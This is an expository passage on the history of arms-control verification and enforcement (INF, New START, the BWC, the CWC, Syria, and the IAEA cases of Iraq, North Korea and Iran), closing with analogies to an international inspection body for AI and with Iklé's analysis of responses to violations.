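Looking inside one missile per visit can be enough to catch significant cheating, because cheating has to be fairly widespread to change the military balance. Suppose a party secretly put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles. If inspectors made ten such checks in a year, choosing missiles at random, their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the party had overloaded only one missile in 20, the chance would fall to 40%, but the party would also have gained far fewer warheads.

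### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had developed it. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for use at sea or in the air. Russia tested the missile this way, then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

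Russia said the missile could fly only 480 km, and it displayed the launch canister in January 2019. It also alleged that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Neither side any longer had the right to inspect the other's equipment. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle the dispute. The NATO allies endorsed the American accusation, but most of the evidence stayed secret.

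In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Ending US compliance was a weak punishment for Russia, which already had its missile. Withdrawal also suited some American officials, who wanted similar missiles to counter China, which had never been a party to the treaty. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first.

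Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind, withholding its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. With less information from each other, both governments relied more on satellites.

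New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so it expired in February 2026. That left the two largest arsenals without any caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides negotiated, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

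By late September the Kremlin said arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the US and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). The Arms Control Association noted in December that no negotiations had started.

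For most of the time the Cold War treaties were in force, each government valued the other's compliance more than its own freedom to act. A third power outside the treaty weakens the incentive to comply, because a party may want to respond to that power even if its treaty partner is fully complying.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons. It allows work on them for peaceful purposes, including defence against disease. A party that suspects another of a breach may ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The convention created no inspectorate. A small support office in Geneva collects annual declarations from the parties, but many do not send them.

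The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible.

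The story lost credibility after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

For almost two decades, the ban did not stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons, and other governments could not prove what it was doing. Inspectors might not have done better, because fermenters that grow anthrax can also make vaccines. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was for weapons, despite their hosts' denials, but Pasechnik had told them what to look for. In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years,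 and Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add an inspectorate. The chairman's 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated specific suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the visits would be unlikely to catch a cheat, who could use legitimate equipment and clean it before inspectors arrived. He also argued that the visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. He thought the protocol would undermine export controls on sensitive biological equipment, which some developing countries wanted to loosen.

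European governments and other supporters thought that a country that cheated would run more risks if it had to keep false records and prepare for visits, even if inspectors could never prove that a country was complying. The two sides disagreed over whether a modest rise in the chance of detection was worth the loss of secrecy. Without American support the talks ended, and in December 2001 the United States tried to close down the negotiating group. The parties took up verification again in a working group set up in 2022. AI raises a similar difficulty, since a developer can use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work.

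Russia made the only formal complaint to the Security Council, in October 2022. It alleged that the United States and Ukraine were running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. Both governments said the laboratories did public-health work, and UN officials said they knew of no such weapons programme. Russia asked the Council to set up a commission of its 15 members to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. The Council has never had to handle a well-supported complaint, so nobody knows how it would treat one.

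### Chemical inspectors and the inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, monitors the destruction of weapons and visits chemical plants whose products could be used to make them. The convention also puts some pressure on countries that have not joined by forbidding its parties to trade certain chemicals with them.

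In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons stockpile in Kentucky. This completed the OPCW-verified destruction of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that states had declared, a total that excludes any agents a state may have hidden. The United States and Russia held most of the declared agents, and both missed the final deadline of April 2012. The other members asked for progress reports but imposed no penalty. The destruction was a great achievement of verification, but these governments had already decided to give up the weapons they declared.

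The convention provides for challenge inspections to find hidden weapons. Any party can request one anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority (31 votes). The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. After they arrive, it can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours. Once they are inside, it may cover equipment and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

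No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused state might demand an inspection in return. If a cheating state used the four and a half days to remove the evidence, inspectors would find nothing and the state would seem innocent. Governments may also fear that a first request after so many years would seem extreme. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, though there would be no record of them.

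If a state is in breach, the Executive Council can ask it to correct the breach by a deadline. If it does not, the Conference, where all members sit, can suspend some of the state's rights. For more serious breaches, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, and in especially grave cases it refers the matter to the UN. No member has a veto in either body, because a two-thirds majority can decide when there is no consensus.

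### Syria

Syria had not joined the convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the next month, under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of which left the country for destruction within a year. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of those chemicals and of all 27 declared production facilities. The threat of force behind this rapid success came from the United States, not from the convention.

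Syria's declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. The Security Council had decided in 2013 that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but doing so would require another vote. In 2015 the Council set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria and its ally Russia denied that the government had used chemical weapons (L'Orient Today, *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

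Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria in February 2017. In October and November Russia vetoed proposals to extend the investigation, which it called biased and unprofessional, and the mandate ran out. The United States had already fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base without the Council's approval. It struck again with Britain and France in April 2018, after an attack on Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after that. But the government was also winning the war by then and had less use for the weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the strikes deterred it.

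In June 2018 OPCW members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. Its new team reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, disclose its remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. The OPCW reported that Syria did none of this.

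The Conference then suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. According to Newsday, the OPCW had never before imposed such a sanction on a member. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* explains that Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but could still attend meetings and remained bound by all its obligations. A majority had judged and penalised a state that a permanent member of the Security Council was protecting. But the penalty was tiny compared with what Assad stood to lose in the war, and he did not change course.

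Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW says that more than 100 places beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have been connected with chemical weapons. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received thousands of pages of documents. They had also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Inspectors already had a legal right to this information under Assad, but they needed a government willing to provide it.

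Syria regained its rights before it had met the conditions for their return. The original decision had required it to complete everything the Council demanded in 2020. In November 2025 the Conference let the Council restore the rights on the basis of progress alone, and declared in its *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about Syria's declaration were still open ten days earlier. Restoring the rights rewarded a government for cooperating. It also showed other states that the members may relax a condition after setting it.

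In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons there since 2014, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. In early November they found more equipment that they believe had a role in making or using such weapons. Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. The government is also preparing the first court hearing for people it suspects of involvement in the chemical weapons programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

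OPCW members have been more cautious with Russia than with Syria, which was a weak state in the middle of a civil war. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and in 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar substance. OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison in both cases, and Russia denied responsibility. Western governments imposed their own sanctions, but the Conference did not suspend Russia's rights. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023, when it failed to win enough votes in an ordinary election.

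## 1991–2026: Iraq, North Korea and Iran after violations were found

By 2022, the IAEA's Board had found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Other governments went furthest to compel Iraq, North Korea and Iran to comply, using trade embargoes, deals and bombing.

| State | Evidence of a violation | Board's finding | First UN sanctions | Position in December 2026 |
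|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991, after the Gulf War | July 1991 | August 1990, over Kuwait | No weapons programme since 1991 |
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | October 2006 | Has nuclear weapons |
| Iran | 2002–2003 | September 2005, and again in June 2025 | December 2006, restored September 2025 | No known bomb, but inspectors cannot find its enriched uranium |

### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. By 1990, IAEA inspectors were visiting the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. On their last routine visit, in November 1990, they correctly concluded that all of it was in place. But engineers in other buildings on the same site had been working on ways to enrich uranium, and Iraq was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Inspectors had routine access only to places where Iraq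 had declared nuclear material.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could react. The Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991. Inspectors learned of the plan only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

In April 1991 the Security Council made much tougher inspections a condition of the ceasefire. Under Resolution 687 Iraq had to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission could go wherever they wanted. The trade embargo the Council had imposed over Kuwait would last until Iraq had disarmed.

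Iraq still tried to hide the programme. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July. In September, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the weapons programme.

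By 1998 the IAEA had removed the bomb-usable uranium, destroyed the main plants and found no sign that Iraq could produce more. It did so with the backing of a victorious army and an embargo that impoverished ordinary Iraqis. Cooperation then broke down over Iraq's other weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for four years.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after the Security Council unanimously gave it a final chance to comply. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and that documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March without a new Council resolution, arguing that Iraq's breaches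 had revived the Council's earlier permission to use force. France and Russia rejected that argument. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

In 1990, inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme because they had too little access. They were right in 2003 that Iraq had no such programme, but the governments that wanted war did not believe them.

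### The Additional Protocol

Governments responded to the failure in Iraq by giving the IAEA more information and access. They started with the rule on new plants. Until then, a state had to send the Agency a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build an enrichment plant in secret and declare it late in construction. From 1992 the Board asked states to accept a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires them to send the design as soon as they decide to build.

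The larger change was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including:

- uranium mines and nuclear waste;
- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material;
- factories that make centrifuges and other specialised equipment;
- exports of such equipment;
- every building on a nuclear site.

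Inspectors can visit to resolve questions or check for undeclared activity. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust. Enrichment plants shed tiny uranium particles whose composition shows how enriched the uranium is. At Tuwaitha these powers would have let inspectors into the buildings next door. The state may still hide commercial secrets and other sensitive details during a visit.

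About 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary. A state that wants to hide something can refuse it, and a state that has only applied it provisionally can stop, as Iran has done twice.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let a safeguards agreement take effect until April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA chemists checked this account against samples from the plant at Yongbyon. Separation removes americium from plutonium, and more then builds up slowly as the plutonium decays, so the amount present shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, but nobody knew how much.

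American satellite images showed two places near Yongbyon that seemed to contain hidden waste, which could have settled the question. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection, which can go beyond declared sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council merely called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors. China opposed sanctions and abstained even from this vote. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but never let inspectors see the waste. The IAEA has never carried out a special inspection against a government's will.

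In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods for later measurement, which destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA Board then suspended most technical aid, one of the few penalties it could impose itself. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. The Clinton administration considered bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon but feared a war that would devastate South Korea.

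Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and opened the way to a deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return it would receive two power reactors and, until the first was running, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It did not have to explain the missing plutonium until the reactor project was well advanced.

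The freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, longer than any penalty has. But in October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium-enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. The Board again reported North Korea to the Security Council, which took no action.

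North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions, more than 13 years after the Board's first finding. The Council tightened them repeatedly, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's main exports and capped its oil imports. By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests. To reverse its decision to build a bomb, the sanctions had to hurt enough to make it give up a weapon that it believed kept it safe. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

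### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran did not yet have to declare the Natanz plant, because it had not accepted modified Code 3.1. But IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had concealed uranium imports and enrichment experiments for years, in breach of its safeguards agreement.

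The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a suspension of enrichment. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions in December 2006 and strengthened them until 2010. American and European measures against Iran's oil sales and banks probably did more economic damage than the Council's sanctions.

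Iran kept enriching uranium but came to want relief from the sanctions. In July 2015 it agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It would also run fewer centrifuges and apply the Additional Protocol again. The American government estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The UN lifted most of its sanctions in January 2016.

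The negotiators had to decide how to bring the sanctions back if Iran cheated. Russia and China might veto new sanctions, and the United States would not lift the old ones unless it could restore them. They agreed on a three-step procedure called snapback, which the Security Council adopted in Resolution 2231.

1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
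2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned automatically when the 30 days ended.

This reversed the Council's usual voting rule. Keeping sanctions lifted, rather than imposing them, required nine votes and no veto, so a single permanent member could restore the sanctions and no other member could stop it.

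Snapback was possible only because the Council had already agreed on sanctions, which it could suspend and bring back. It could not create new penalties, and under Resolution 2231 it was due to expire in October 2025. A treaty on a new subject, such as AI, would have no old sanctions to restore. Governments would have to agree on penalties at the start, as Baruch wanted, and suspend them until they were needed.

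In May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts his government's argument that the deal gave Iran too much and provided too little inspection. The United States restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so Iran lost much of what it had bargained for. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60%.

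Leaving the deal also weakened the United States' control over snapback. When it tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, 13 of the other 14 Council members objected that it was no longer part of the deal, and the Council took no action.

### The June 2025 finding and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Iran argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that inspectors had no evidence of diversion to military use.

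The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in late August, shortly before the mechanism was due to expire. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required resolution to keep sanctions lifted. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, according to The Independent's *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote* (2025). On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the deal, and with it the sanctions relief, until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's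 *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025). Their proposal also got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*. The sanctions that returned that weekend included an arms embargo, asset freezes and bans on nuclear and missile technology.

The mechanism had therefore worked as designed, but Russia did not accept the result. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the three European governments had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had no legal grounds to trigger snapback (UN News, 2025). The voting rule could restore the legal duty to apply sanctions but could not make Russian or Chinese officials enforce them.

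The sanctions did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites either. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks, as Rafael Grossi told the Board in an IAEA statement (2025). On 20 November the Board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

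### War and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes its terms. Iran reaffirmed that it would never develop nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States agreed to end all sanctions, including the UN's. The two sides set an extendable 60-day period to negotiate the details.

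Within a week Iran said it would not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Fighting resumed about two weeks after the deal was announced. In October both governments threatened to escalate, and CNN reported that American plans for new strikes included nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and removed Vice President JD Vance from the negotiations, according to the association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

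IAEA inspectors still have very little access in Iran. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one other location. Since the war began, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr site, whose reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. Their most recent reported visit was on 12–15 September.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium before the June 2025 attacks, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material and estimated the rest from operating records. If all 440.9 kg were enriched to the full 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as a significant quantity, so this would be enough for about ten bombs. Most of the work of enriching the material to weapons grade is already done, and a small number of centrifuges could finish it.

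Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where all this uranium is. The Agency normally checks such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not checked this uranium for 17 months. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images show vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance, but cannot show whether anyone is moving uranium.

The IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant is, whether it still works or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they cannot say how many centrifuges Iran could install at the plant.

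Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to access and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

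The IAEA holds that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. But Iran has a practical reason for secrecy, since an accurate list of where its uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it.

Even the IAEA's Board moved slowly. In June 2026 it expressed regret that Iran had not corrected its violations in a year, but its published resolution left open when it would report Iran to the Security Council. It sent the report in September.

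### Bombing as enforcement

The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards, without the Council's authorisation, and the Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then turned to secret uranium enrichment, and historians disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. The Council also did not authorise the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

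No sanction had set Iran's enrichment back as far and as quickly as the bombing of June 2025 did. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). It saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the plants that were hit.

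But the strikes also damaged what Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calls the "international transparency and verification regime". Before the strikes, inspectors could check Iran's 60% enriched uranium and report if Iran moved it. Afterwards, Iran had far fewer working centrifuges, but other governments were much less likely to detect a small secret plant.

The 2026 war seems to have changed less. The Algemeiner reported in *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change Despite War* that the IAEA's assessment of the programme in June was much the same as before the fighting. This is only weak evidence that the bombing achieved nothing, because inspectors could not enter the places where they would have seen a difference.

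Force led to better inspection in Iraq in 1991. Saddam had lost a war, and the UN Security Council required access as part of the ceasefire and barred Iraq from selling oil until he complied. Neither the 1998 strikes on Iraq nor the attacks on Iran came with such terms, and inspectors lost access in both countries.

### South Africa and Libya

Disarmament has been much easier to verify when a government wanted to prove it had disarmed. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled them by the time it joined the NPT in July 1991. It gave inspectors its production records and let them go wherever they asked. The inspectors compared the amount of uranium its plants could have made with the amount it declared, and by late 1993 they had found no sign that any was missing.

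In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan but had not yet enriched uranium on any useful scale. American and British teams removed the most sensitive equipment within weeks, while the IAEA verified the work. In March 2004 the IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council only for information.

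Libya had wanted to end years of sanctions and isolation, and for a time it did. In 2011 rebels supported by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons. A state considering disarmament has to believe that other governments will leave it alone afterwards, and the IAEA cannot promise that.

### Failed inspections or failed responses

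Critics of inspection can point to several serious misses. Routine inspectors did not find Iraq's enrichment programme. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and Western intelligence services discovered a second plant, at Fordow, before Iran declared it in 2009. The Additional Protocol has improved the odds of finding such sites, but only where governments apply it.

The later record better fits the explanation that inspectors did their job but governments could not agree on a response. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months. They were right about Iraq in 2003, and they confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 deal until after the United States left it. Governments made the decisions that mattered in these cases, including China's resistance to sanctions on North Korea and Trump's exit from the Iran deal.

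The two explanations overlap, though, because inspectors need governments' help to gain access to sites. If the Security Council had forced North Korea to open the waste sites, inspectors might have established how much plutonium it had. Because the Council was unwilling to do so, North Korea's refusal ended the investigation.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a related argument in June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he noted that the Agency had good access and was widely trusted, and that almost nobody doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He favours a similar body for AI but thinks it could not decide what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules.

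Brundage may overstate how much trust there was, since Iran, Russia and China all disputed the Board's interpretation of the evidence. But there was little disagreement over Iran's enrichment level, because Iran openly said it was enriching to 60%. The harder question was whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and Brundage notes that even the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. He calls this the "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure uranium but not a government's intentions, and other governments that fear the worst may attack before the evidence is clear.

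Brundage expects the same difficulty with AI. Inspectors might be able to keep track of the ten largest data centres but not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up its research. Governments might also have much less time to respond. The 2015 deal was meant to give them about a year if Iran tried to build a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though he says nobody knows yet. Iran's first UN sanctions came 15 months after a finding against it, and North Korea's came more than 13 years after.

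## 1961–2022: The dispute over whether treaties need penalties

The American strategist Fred Iklé predicted this reluctance to act before the NPT existed. In January 1961, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, he published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The governments' experts were mostly debating whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé replied that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). Lawyers and political scientists have argued ever since about how much treaties depend on the reaction to violations.

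### Why the injured side may do nothing

Iklé had examined the possible reactions to a violation in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. The injured government might have larger plans that depended on good relations with the violator, and might not want to risk them over a violation that had already happened. It would also need evidence that its own public found authoritative and impartial.

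Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A "restorative" response puts the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. Iklé thought this was a weak deterrent because a violator who escapes detection gains an advantage, and one who is caught ends up level, or as he put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In a "punitive" response, the injured side treats the violation as proof of hostile intent and builds up its forces until the violator is worse off than before. The injured side's citizens then have to pay for more weapons and live with a more dangerous arms race.

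Restoration does hurt a violator that values the treaty, because the treaty ends. Iklé's coin toss applies to a government that signed without caring much about the other side's restraint.

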